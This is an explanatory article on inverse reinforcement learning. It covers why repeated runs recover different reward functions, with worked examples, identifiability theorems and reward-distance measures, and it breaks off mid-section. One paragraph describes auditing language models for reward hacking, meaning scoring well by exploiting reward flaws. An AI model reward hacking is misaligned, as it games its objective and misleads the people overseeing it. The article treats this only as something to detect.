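# Why Repeated Runs of Inverse Reinforcement Learning Recover Different Rewards, and How to Reduce the Variation

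## What inverse reinforcement learning computes and what can differ between runs

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour, such as recordings of a driver, a pilot or a pedestrian. A reward function assigns a number to each action an agent can take in each situation, and a higher number means a better outcome for the agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible, whereas IRL searches for a reward function that would explain the behaviour it is given.

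*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) explains that IRL is appealing because good reward functions are often hard to write by hand, while recordings of the desired behaviour are easier to get. Engineers have used IRL to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from an expert's flights and to predict taxi routes.

Running the same inverse reinforcement learning method twice on the same recordings can produce two different reward functions. Policies trained on them can imitate the demonstrator equally well.

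### A commuter with two routes

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates IRL with a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's example routes. A simplified version of this example is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

A commuter drives from home to the office. Each intersection is a *state*, and each road the commuter can turn into is an *action*. *Transitions* give the probability of reaching each next state after an action. Here each road always leads to the same intersection, but a possible road closure would make the outcome uncertain. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step into the future, so at 0.9 a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 7.29 now. The commute is short, so the discount factor here is 1. *Demonstrations*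 are the recorded trips, each a sequence of states and actions.

Suppose the ring road has one stop sign and takes 12 minutes, while the road through the centre has three stop signs and takes 8. In ten recorded trips, the commuter took the ring road eight times. IRL searches for the penalties per stop sign and per minute that would produce this habit. A program could instead copy the habit directly, which is called behaviour cloning, but it would have no examples to copy at an intersection the commuter never visited.

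### The loop

Most IRL methods repeat the same few steps. Take stop signs alone for the moment and leave the minutes out.

1. Propose a reward. Let the price of a stop sign start at 0.
2. Find a policy for that reward. The example uses an entropy-regularised policy, which maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, so that better actions are more likely but none is excluded. With nothing to choose between the routes, it takes each half the time.
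3. Compare the policy with the demonstrations. The policy meets 2 stop signs per trip on average, and the commuter met 1.4.
4. Adjust the reward. The policy meets too many stop signs, so the reward for a stop sign goes down.
5. Repeat until the averages agree. They agree at a reward of −0.69 per stop sign, where the policy takes the ring road 80% of the time.

Step 2, the *inner loop*, is a full reinforcement learning problem, and Arora and Doshi point out that it takes up most of the computing time in each round. It can be solved exactly when the choice is between two routes. For a walking robot, it returns an approximate policy learned from random samples, and any error in that policy enters the comparison in step 3.

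IRL methods differ mainly in how they compare the policy with the demonstrator and adjust the reward. Maximum-margin methods look for a reward under which the demonstrator scores much higher than every alternative policy, while adversarial IRL trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's behavior from the policy's. A few recent methods don't use this cycle. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) presents a method that runs in stages and recovers the reward only in the last one.

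### The maximum-entropy objective

The commuter example follows maximum causal entropy IRL, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe as the most popular formulation of the problem. Its objective fits in one line:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\left\{\frac{G_\theta(\tau_1)+\dots+G_\theta(\tau_N)}{N}-V_\theta\right\}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the reward function, which may be a single penalty per stop sign or the many weights of a neural network. $\hat\theta$ is the values the run returns. $\tau_1$ to $\tau_N$ are the $N$ demonstrations, all with the same starting state and the same number of steps. $G_\theta(\tau_1)$ is the total reward the first demonstration collects under $\theta$, after the discount factor reduces the later rewards, so the fraction is the average total over the demonstrations.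 $V_\theta$ is the highest expected total, reward plus randomness bonus, that any policy can achieve from that starting state.

The objective favours a reward under which the demonstrations score close to the best achievable total. Raising every reward by the same amount raises the demonstrations' score and the best achievable total equally. This leaves a small ambiguity, because the original and raised rewards fit equally well.

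Gleave and Toyer show that maximising this expression is equivalent to making the demonstrations as probable as possible under the entropy-regularised policy. They also show that its slope is the demonstrations' average minus the policy's average, the comparison in step 3. The randomness bonus lets the model treat imperfect choices as occasional mistakes. Without it, the commuter's two trips through the centre would be impossible under any reward that ranked the ring road higher.

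A related problem, inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), takes the reward as known and infers a constraint function, which forbids or penalizes the states and actions a demonstrator avoids. IRL would explain the commuter's detour by the reward assigned to each road, whereas ICRL would take the commuter's preference for a short drive as known and infer that something about the centre is off limits.

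### What may change between runs

A *run* is one execution of an IRL method, from initialisation to final reward. *Across-run variance* is how much the recovered reward function differs between runs of the same method on the same problem. Changing the features or the discount factor makes it a different method, so the resulting difference does not count as across-run variance.

The starting values can change the recovered reward even when everything else is exact. Suppose the example includes minutes again, so that the reward has two weights. Infinitely many pairs of weights make the ring road better by 1.39 in total and so give the same 80% probability of taking it. The pair the loop reaches depends on where it starts. If both weights start at 0 and the loop follows the slope in small steps, it ends at −0.14 per stop sign and +0.28 per minute, which implies that the commuter prefers longer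 drives. If both start at −1, it ends at −1.34 per stop sign and −0.32 per minute. In a neural network, the random initial weights take the place of these two starting values.

The demonstrations are also a sample of the demonstrator's behavior, so they can differ between runs. If a commuter takes the ring road on 80% of trips in the long run, a sample of ten trips has only about a 30% chance of containing exactly eight ring-road trips. With stop signs as the only feature, seven ring-road trips out of ten give a reward weight of −0.42 per stop sign, and nine give −1.10. An experimenter can remove this source of variation by reusing the same recordings in every run, or vary the recordings to measure how much the result depends on them.

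Inner-loop randomness is harder to remove because reinforcement learning explores randomly. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two training objectives and ran one of them with three seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices). The runs scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on the same behavioural measure, so even the sign depended on the seed. The spread across runs exceeded the difference between the two objectives. These runs used ordinary reinforcement learning rather than IRL, but an IRL run typically includes such a process.

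Hardware is the least obvious source of variation between runs. In *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) ran identical code with identical seeds twice on a cluster of mixed processors. Of 832 experimental cells, 443 gave different results. One cell produced 1.604167 collisions both times on one type of processor and 2.000000 both times on another. Tiny differences in arithmetic caused this, and they grew because many independent learners shared one environment. Averages over eight seeds moved by only about 4%, and a single-agent problem may well be less sensitive. The study measured the behaviour of trained agents, not a recovered reward, but in an IRL loop such a difference would affect the reward the next time the agent's behaviour was compared with the expert's.

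A seed therefore controls less of a run than people tend to assume. In one experiment in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), the seed set the network's initial weights and the training randomness but not the order of the simulated episodes, so two runs with the same seed could still differ.

### Reward variance, behaviour variance and error

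The two rewards recovered from the commuter's ten trips are very different, but they produce identical policies.

This also happens in real data, but to a lesser degree. Kim and colleagues fitted an adversarial IRL method to data from 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Between runs, the raw rewards correlated at about 0.80 on the street task and 0.87 on the highway task. The share of actions the policy predicted correctly in new episodes ranged only from 0.643 to 0.651 on the street task and from 0.715 to 0.720 on the highway task.

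A correlation of 0.80 means that one run's reward accounts for roughly 64% of the variation in another's. The correlation alone doesn't show how much the rest matters. Gleave and Toyer note that some differences between rewards never change the optimal policy, while others do, perhaps only in states that no demonstration visited. The steady accuracy doesn't show that the policies agree either, because two policies can each be right 65% of the time and be wrong in different states.

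Unlike both kinds of variance, error measures how far a run's result is from the truth rather than from another run's result. Suppose the commuter's true reward weights are −1.34 per stop sign and −0.32 per minute. A laboratory that always starts its weights at 0 will get −0.14 and +0.28 every time. Its across-run variance is zero, but both weights are wrong, and the weight on minutes has the wrong sign.

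Arora and Doshi describe three ways to measure error. The distance between the learned and true rewards is misleading because rescaling a reward changes the distance but not the optimal behaviour. Counting the states where the learned and true policies disagree is also misleading, because one wrong action in a critical state can ruin the task. They settle on *inverse learning error*, which is the value lost, under the true reward, by following the learned policy. Computing it requires the true reward, so it suits test problems where the experimenter chose that reward. It also tests the learned reward only by the behaviour it produces in one environment, so the laboratory's wrong answer has an inverse learning error of zero on the commuter's own two routes.

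### Who needs a stable reward

Suppose the commuter moves to a new town, with a 20-minute route that has no stop signs and a 10-minute route that has one. The car takes the long route 95% of the time under the reward from the run that started at 0, but 13% of the time under the reward from the run that started at −1. If the second reward is the true one, using the first is as bad for the commuter as adding nearly five minutes to each trip.

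Anyone who reuses a reward in a new setting faces this risk, and reuse is one of the main arguments for IRL. Arora and Doshi argue that a reward transfers better than a policy, because even a slight change in the environment can make a policy useless while the preferences behind it still hold. This argument is right about the true reward but much weaker for whichever reward one run happened to return. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives an example on a grid whose edges wrap around. Two rewards are the same under one set of transitions, where both give 1 for a move right and −1 for a move left, but they differ greatly under another set. Behaviour observed under the first set is therefore not enough to distinguish them.

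People who use the recovered reward to explain behaviour need stability just as much. *IR³* (2026) describes a method for recovering the reward a language model was trained on, in order to detect reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well by exploiting flaws in the reward. If the diagnosis changed with the seed, an auditor could report little with confidence. The auditor also needs the recovered reward to be correct, so the experiments use five existing reward models as known answers, with three seeds for each.

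Psychologists who use a fitted model to describe a person are in a similar position. Kim and colleagues also inferred how far ahead each participant looked. On the highway task, the change in that depth near another car correlated with impulsivity at 0.42 after they controlled for task score. The measure's reproducibility across seeds was only 0.17 to 0.28, so they were right to average it over three seeds.

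Recovering the true reward matters less to someone who wants only a policy for the same environment. Gammelli and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a weight vector of length at most 1. If the policy's expected feature totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, then its value under the true reward is within ε of the expert's value, whatever those weights are. This guarantee holds even if the recovered reward is wrong, provided that the features are the right ones and the environment stays the same.

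Such a user may not need IRL. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, behaviour cloning predicted more actions correctly than their IRL method did, with 68.9% against 64.7% on the street task and 79.4% against 71.8% on the highway task.

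## Why one set of demonstrations fits many rewards

The commuter's ten trips fitted infinitely many pairs of reward weights, and ten thousand trips would too. This is called *non-identifiability*, which means that even unlimited demonstrations can fit more than one reward function. The *feasible reward set* contains every reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal. A successful IRL run returns one member of this set, but the data don't determine which one.

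### Demonstrators who always act optimally

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), called this problem degeneracy. The extreme case is a constant reward. If every action in every state gives a reward of 5, no policy collects more than any other, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. If we know only that the demonstrator is optimal, no amount of data can rule out a constant reward.

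Ng and Russell also worked out which other rewards fit. For rewards that depend only on the state, Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result as follows. A policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ge 0$$

Here $R$ is the vector of state rewards, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $I$ is the identity matrix. $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ are the matrices of transition probabilities under the policy $\pi$ and under action $a$. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the value of each state, which is the expected total discounted reward from that state under $\pi$. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the average value of the next state is at least as high under the policy as under any other action.

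Many rewards satisfy this condition even in a world with only two states, A and B. The action "stay" keeps the agent where it is, and "go" moves it to the other state. If the agent always goes from A and always stays in B, the condition reduces to $R(B)\ge R(A)$. The reward for B may be slightly higher than the reward for A or a thousand times higher, and a constant reward satisfies the condition with equality.

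Part of this ambiguity is only a matter of units, since adding the same amount to all the rewards or multiplying them by a positive number changes no decision. The rest is more serious, as one of Amin and Singh's examples shows. An agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x has a reward, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller one and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both explanations fit every move in that maze, but they predict different behaviour in a maze where x is far away and y is close.

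Amin and Singh also measured the resulting error on 10-by-10 grids. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. They gave the learner the agent's complete policy in a single maze and chose a reward with Ng and Russell's rule, which favours rewards that make the demonstrated action much better than the next-best one and penalises large rewards. They tried over a thousand combinations of maze and penalty strength. Even with the best combination, the inferred reward for at least one square was wrong by more than 5 on average.

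### The theorem of Cao, Cohen and Szpruch

An entropy-regularised demonstrator reveals more about the reward. It would choose all actions equally often under a constant reward, so if it favours one action, the reward is not constant. The frequencies also indicate how much better one action is than another, because the demonstrator chooses a much better action more often than a slightly better one.

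Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity is left. Take a policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, and choose any number $v(s)$ for each state $s$. Then

$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]+v(s)$$

is a reward that yields $\pi$. The number $\lambda$ is the weight on the randomness bonus, and $\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$ is the average of $v$ over the states that may follow action $a$ in state $s$. The function $v$ turns out to be the *value function* of this reward: $v(s)$ is the highest total, reward plus bonus, that the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards. For each choice of $v$ there is only one such reward.

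The first half of the proof shows that every reward that yields $\pi$ has this form. An entropy-regularised agent chooses action $a$ with probability $\exp((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda)$, where $V$ is the value function and $Q(s,a)=f(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ is the value of taking $a$ in state $s$, including what follows. Taking logarithms and solving for $f$ gives the formula, with $V$ in place of $v$.

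The other half of the proof starts from an arbitrary $v$ and the $f$ that the formula assigns to it. If later states have the values $v$, then $Q(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)$. The value of a state is $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the sum of $\exp(Q/\lambda)$ over the actions, which equals $v(s)$ because the probabilities in $\pi$ add up to 1. So assuming the values $v$ gives the same values back, and the agent's choice probabilities are $\pi$.

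The function $v$ is the only value function for this reward. Suppose the true values exceeded $v$ in some states. The largest excess could come only from excesses in later states, discounted by $\gamma$, so it would be at most $\gamma$ times itself. That is impossible for a positive number because $\gamma$ is below 1. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that the true values cannot fall below $v$.

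Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers, but the policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves $n$ free values, one per state, which are the values of $v$. One of these degrees of freedom is trivial, because raising $v$ by the same amount $c$ in every state raises every reward by $(1-\gamma)c$, which affects no decision.

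Magnac and Thesmar had already established a version of this result in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice models, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). Economists use these models to infer what people value from their decisions over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula for tasks with a fixed number of steps, where $v$ may change at every step, so each state has a free value at each step. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones.

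### Two rewards for one policy

Suppose the agent in the two-state world now makes some mistakes. It moves from A to B with probability 0.8 and stays in B with probability 0.8. Let $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$. The table applies the formula with $v=0$ in both states, labeled "myopic", and with $v=0$ in A and $v=2$ in B, labeled "destination".

| State and action | Probability | Myopic reward, v = (0, 0) | Its action value Q | Destination reward, v = (0, 2) | Its action value Q |
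|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| A, go | 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.22 | −0.22 |
| B, stay | 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.78 | 1.78 |
| B, go | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

For example, the destination reward for staying in B is log 0.8 (about −0.22), minus half the next state's value (½ × 2), plus the current state's value (2), which gives about 0.78.

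We can check that both rewards produce the same policy by taking the exponential of each action value and dividing by the total for that state. Under the myopic reward, the exponentials are 0.2 and 0.8 in each state and already add up to 1. Under the destination reward, the exponentials in A are the same. In B they are about 5.9 for staying and 1.5 for going, and dividing by their total, about 7.4, gives 0.8 and 0.2 again. The logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, the value assumed for B.

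The agent leaves A for a different reason under each reward. Under the myopic reward, leaving gives 1.39 more immediate reward than staying. Under the destination reward, leaving gives only 0.39 more immediate reward, and the remaining 1.00 is the discounted value of being in B afterwards. Behaviour depends on the sum of the two parts, and Cao and colleagues identify this mixing of immediate and future reward as the root of the problem. They also point out that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly treat the demonstrator as myopic, because the way they assign probabilities to trajectories amounts to assuming a constant $v$.

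The two rewards lead to different behavior when the environment changes. Suppose the door out of A jams, so that "go" now leaves the agent in A. Both actions then lead to the same future, so only the immediate rewards affect the agent's choice. The agent would still try the door 80% of the time under the myopic reward and about 60% of the time under the destination reward.

### Potential shaping

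Subtracting the myopic reward from the destination reward leaves 0, −1, 1 and 2, in the order of the table. These differences are an example of *potential shaping*, which gives each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward of every move from $s$ to $s'$. Here the potentials are 0 for A and −2 for B.

Shaping does not change optimal behaviour because its terms cancel along any trajectory. Arriving in a state adds that state's discounted potential, and the next step subtracts the same amount. Over an endless trajectory, only the starting state's potential remains, and the agent's actions cannot affect it. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

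The two rewards still made different predictions when the door jammed because the formula gives a reward for each state and action, already averaged over the next state. The destination reward subtracts 1 for going from A to offset the value of arriving in B. When the door jams, the agent doesn't arrive but still loses the 1. If the reward depended on the arrival itself, the 1 would be subtracted only when the agent arrived.

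If a reward depends on the next state, it can also be changed without affecting the policy by altering the rewards for different next states while keeping their average the same for each state and action. For example, if a road is closed half the time, a reward of 1 for trying it whether or not it is open has the same average as a reward of 2 when it is open and 0 when it is closed, so both give the same policy. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) call this change S′-redistribution and prove that an entropy-regularised policy determines the reward up to exactly potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

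### Rewards that depend only on the state

An assumption about the form of the reward can shrink the feasible set. Suppose that the reward in the two-state world depends only on the agent's state, not its action. Then staying and going must have the same reward in each state. This holds only if the value of B is 2.77 higher than that of A, which makes the reward of B 2.77 higher as well. This agent's occasional mistakes determine the size of the difference, whereas an always-optimal agent's demonstrations showed only that B was at least as good as A.

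The assumption is strong. If the agent stayed in B 70% of the time instead of 80%, no state-only reward would fit, because the choices in A and B would require different gaps. Cao and colleagues give the general condition for such a reward to exist, which has far more equations than unknowns when there are many actions.

Even when a state-only reward exists, it need not be unique. For example, a traveller with a discount factor of 0.9 who spends every day in some town and every night on some train will make the same choices if the reward of every town rises by 9 and that of every train falls by 10. Other restrictions also help only partly. Cao and colleagues find that three free values remain for a class of control problems where the state and the action are single numbers and the reward is quadratic. One of the three is the harmless constant.

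If the true reward violates the restriction, every run can recover the same wrong reward. A state-only method would give a gap of 2.77 between the states even if the agent's true reward were the myopic reward, which depends on the action.

### Six runs with the exact policy known

Cao and colleagues tested the theorem numerically. They generated a random true reward and a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions, using $\lambda=1$ and a discount factor of 0.95. They gave the learner the exact optimal policy and the exact transition probabilities, which removed sampling error. There was also no inner loop to add noise.

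The learner adjusted a reward $R$ and a value function $v$ together to minimise the squared difference between the true policy and the policy they implied. It ran for 2,000 steps with Adam, a common optimisation algorithm, from 6 random initialisations drawn from the same distribution as the true reward and environment. The loss fell quickly to nearly zero, and the learned policy differed from the true one by on the order of one part in ten thousand, but none of the runs recovered the true reward. When the learner was also given the optimal policy for a second discount factor, runs from the same six initialisations recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from some numerical error.

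The general claim is a theorem, so it does not rest on this experiment, which used only one small random environment. The experiment is useful because it shows how the theorem plays out during training. The loss curve and the policy both looked successful, so someone without access to the true reward would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### How a run ends up with one reward

The learner in that experiment had to choose 60 numbers, 50 for the reward and 10 for the value function, to match only 50 probabilities, so the perfect solutions form a 10-dimensional set. The loss is at its minimum everywhere on this set, so the slope there is zero and a run stops at whichever solution it reaches first.

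The two-state world is small enough that we can work out where a run stops. Suppose a method uses gradient descent to adjust the four rewards directly, with a loss that depends only on the resulting policy. Potential shaping never changes the policy, so the gradient has no component in any shaping direction. The part of the starting reward that lies in those directions therefore never changes, and the run stops at the feasible reward closest to its starting point.

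If all four rewards start at 0, the run ends at −0.83 for staying in A, 0.28 for going from A, 0.83 for staying in B and −0.28 for going from B. If the two rewards in B start at 2 instead, the run ends at −0.23, 0.08, 2.23 and 1.92, in the same order. Both results reproduce the 80% policy exactly. But because of the starting values, not the demonstrations, going from A has a higher reward than going from B in the first run and a much lower one in the second.

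The choice of optimiser also affects which reward a run recovers. Adam scales the step for each reward parameter separately, based on that parameter's recent slopes, so its steps can move along the valley floor even though the slope has no component in that direction. Two optimisers can therefore start from the same reward and stop at different ones. Longer training would not remove the difference, because both have already minimised the loss.

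### States the demonstrations never visit

The theorem assumes that the policy is known in every state, but recordings show it only in the states the demonstrator visited. Amin and Singh treat a recorded trajectory as a partial policy. A reward is then feasible if it makes some completion of that partial policy optimal, so the feasible set is at least as large as it would be if the full policy were known.

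How much the freedom in the reward grows depends on the demonstrator. An entropy-regularised agent eventually tries every action, so with unlimited data it visits every state it can reach from its starting point. Skalse and colleagues show that the only additional freedom is then in the rewards for moves the agent can never make, which can take any value.

An agent that always acts optimally may avoid large parts of the environment that it could easily reach. Its demonstrations only loosely constrain the rewards there. If a commuter never enters the old town, its streets may be pleasant or unpleasant in almost any pattern, as long as driving there would not have been better overall. The commuter's avoidance is therefore some evidence about the district as a whole, but very little about any particular street.

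Real datasets are finite, which blurs the distinction. An entropy-regularised driver would enter the old town eventually, but perhaps not in the ten recorded trips. If a neural network represents the reward, its values in unrecorded places depend on its initial weights and on how it generalises from the recorded streets. Runs are likely to assign different rewards there, with no effect on how well they imitate the recordings.

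### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. According to Skalse and colleagues, it is harmless for a given use if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in that use.

Ambiguity in the reward matters least to a user who wants a good policy for the environment where the demonstrations came from. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) shows that if the demonstrator is entropy-regularised, every feasible reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. Each also ranks all policies in the same order, because shaping changes every policy's score by the same amount. All six runs of Cao and colleagues would therefore have succeeded for this user. Any two feasible rewards are at distance zero under the measures of distance between rewards that Skalse develops.

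The guarantee is weaker if the demonstrator always acts optimally. The feasible rewards still agree on which policies are optimal, provided that the demonstrator uses every optimal action. Otherwise, an action the demonstrator never took might be equally good, and the constant reward would fit the demonstrations again. But even with this condition, the feasible rewards may rank the other policies differently, except in a world with one state and two actions. For example, a commuter who always takes the ring road shows that it is the best route, but not whether the tunnel is better than the city centre.

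That gap matters in practice because reinforcement learning often fails to find the best policy. A learner that misses the ring road may settle on a different second choice depending on which of two feasible rewards it is given. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies, not just the top of it.

In a new environment, the guarantees fail for both kinds of demonstrator. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when the reward may depend on the next state, the rewards that fit the demonstrations can have any average for a given state and action if their outcome probabilities have changed. For example, on the road that was closed half the time, a reward of 124.75 when it is open and −122.75 when it is closed averages 1, so it fits the old behaviour just as well as a reward of 1 in both cases. If the road is later open 90% of the time, the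 first reward averages 100, while the second still averages 1.

This is a worst case, and few methods would return so strange a reward. The result also requires rewards that depend on the next state. If they depend only on the state and action, redistribution is impossible and only shaping remains. Shaping is milder, but it still changes a prediction from 80% to 60% in the jammed-door example. The ambiguity is a bigger problem for an auditor or psychologist who wants to infer motives from the reward, because the myopic and destination rewards already imply different motives in the original environment.

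### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

All of these guarantees assume that the demonstrator fits the method's model of behavior, but people do not quite fit any of the standard models. Skalse argues that researchers can make the models more accurate by adding findings from psychology or by learning the model from data, but cannot realistically eliminate all error. It therefore matters how much model error the inference can tolerate.

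Skalse and Abate looked for the exact conditions under which a wrong model still leads to an acceptable reward in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, concludes that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

One way this can happen is that the formula of Cao and colleagues contains the logarithm of the policy, which is very sensitive to small changes in the probabilities of rare actions. Suppose a demonstrator's preferences would lead to some action once in 1,000 visits, but slips of attention raise that to once in 100. The policy changes by less than one percentage point, but with $\lambda=1$ and $v$ held fixed, the inferred reward for the action rises by 2.3. That is more than the 1.39 it would rise if the action's probability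 went from 20% to 80%. Sampling error in the estimated policy can distort the reward in the same way, so *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats controlling this error as a central part of recovering a reward.

A wrong discount factor is harder to notice. Suppose the two-state agent's true reward depends only on the state, with B worth 2.77 more than A. An analyst who correctly assumes a state-only reward but sets the discount factor to 0.9 instead of 0.5 will infer a difference of 1.54. The fitted policy still matches the demonstrations exactly, and every run returns the same difference, so neither the fit nor the agreement between runs reveals the mistake.

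## Measuring the difference between two recovered rewards

The myopic and destination rewards from the two-state world produce the same behaviour, but their correlation across the four state-action pairs is only 0.19. If one run recovered the myopic reward and another recovered the destination reward, the correlation alone would make it seem that the method had reproduced almost nothing.

Raw correlation can also be high when two rewards produce exactly opposite behavior. Suppose one run returns the myopic reward and the other returns its negative, under which the agent stays in A and leaves B 80% of the time. If both also contain the same large shaping term, from a potential of −20 at B, their correlation is 0.99.

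Researchers still use raw correlation to compare rewards. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to compare recovered and true rewards because it ignores scale and constant shifts, and *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* also uses rank correlation. Neither measure removes differences due to potential shaping, so the correlation of about 0.80 that Kim and colleagues found between seeds may overstate or understate the real disagreement.

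### EPIC distance

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a measure that ignores shaping. EPIC relies on *canonicalisation*, rewriting rewards in a standard form so that equivalent ones become equal.

The first step removes the shaping. EPIC replaces each reward $R(s,a,s')$, for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$, with

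$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,m(s')-m(s)-\gamma\,\bar m$$

Here $m(s)$ is the average reward for moves from $s$, with the action and next state drawn independently from distributions the experimenter chooses, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m(s)$ over states drawn in the same way. A potential at $s$ changes the reward for every move from $s$ by the same amount, so subtracting $m(s)$ cancels it. Adding the discounted $m(s')$ cancels the potential at $s'$. The last term is a constant that centres the result.

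The second step removes scale, and the third compares the two canonical rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, the *coverage distribution*. The Pearson correlation $\rho$ does both steps, and the EPIC distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

The table shows the first step applied to the two-state example, with states and actions drawn uniformly. The shaping term is a function of $(s,a,s')$, so it depends on the next state.

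| Move | Myopic reward | Shaping term | Destination reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −1.61 | 0 | −1.61 | −0.69 |
| A, go to B | −0.22 | −1 | −1.22 | 0.69 |
| B, stay | −0.22 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| B, go to A | −1.61 | 2 | 0.39 | −0.69 |

For example, the destination reward averages −1.416 over moves from A, 0.584 over moves from B and −0.416 overall. The canonical value for the move from A to B is −1.223 + ½ × 0.584 + 1.416 + ½ × 0.416, which equals 0.693. The two canonical rewards are identical, so their EPIC distance is zero.

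A small EPIC distance also limits *regret*, the value lost under one reward by following a policy that is optimal for the other. For finite environments, Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the size of the reward and $K$ grows if the optimal policies often make moves that the coverage distribution rarely samples. The bound holds under any transitions, but it is loose. If every reward is +1 or −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, two policies can never differ by more than 200 in value. The bound falls below 200 only for distances under 0.125, even at the smallest possible $K$, which is 1.

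EPIC distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so if two runs return rewards 0.6 apart, at least one of them must be 0.3 or more from the true reward. Disagreement between runs therefore proves error even when the true reward is unknown, but agreement is weaker evidence that the runs are correct. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a large cluster of similar rewards from different methods or data is more likely to be correct, but runs that share a wrong discount factor can form a tight cluster around a wrong reward.

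Measuring variation across runs requires comparing the recovered rewards pair by pair, because their distances from the true reward don't determine their distances from each other. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation of EPIC distance to the true reward. This measures error well, but two rewards that are both exactly 0.40 from the true reward can be up to 0.73 apart, about the same distance as between unrelated rewards.

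### Rewards that leave out the next state

Many IRL methods learn a reward that depends only on the state and action. When the destination reward is written this way, as in the jammed-door example, it loses 1 for trying to go from A to B, even if the agent doesn't get there.

EPIC draws the next state independently of the action, so it pairs "go from A" with arrival in A, which never happens in the two-state world. If the comparison also covers all eight combinations of state, action and next state, the two rewards have a canonical correlation of 0.36 and an EPIC distance of 0.57. If it covers only the four possible moves, in equal proportions, the distance is zero again, but only because this world is so symmetric. With three stays for every go, the distance is 0.14. Some shaping remains because the formula cancels it exactly only when the shaping term depends on the next state.

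Learned rewards have a related problem, because a neural network's output for an impossible move depends mostly on its initial weights. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) shows that these outputs can make EPIC distances inaccurate. Two runs could then look different because of moves no agent can make. The paper proposes DARD, a variant of EPIC that uses a model of the environment to stay closer to realistic moves.

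Even possible moves may be missing from the sample. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10-by-10 grid, which has at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state. An agent that can only step to a neighbouring square experiences fewer than 400 of them. The paper finds that both EPIC and DARD are sensitive to unsampled moves, and proposes a distance with extra averaging terms to compensate.

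### STARC metrics

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, deal with the next-state problem directly. STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances whose canonicalisation removes both potential shaping and S′-redistribution. One member of the family uses

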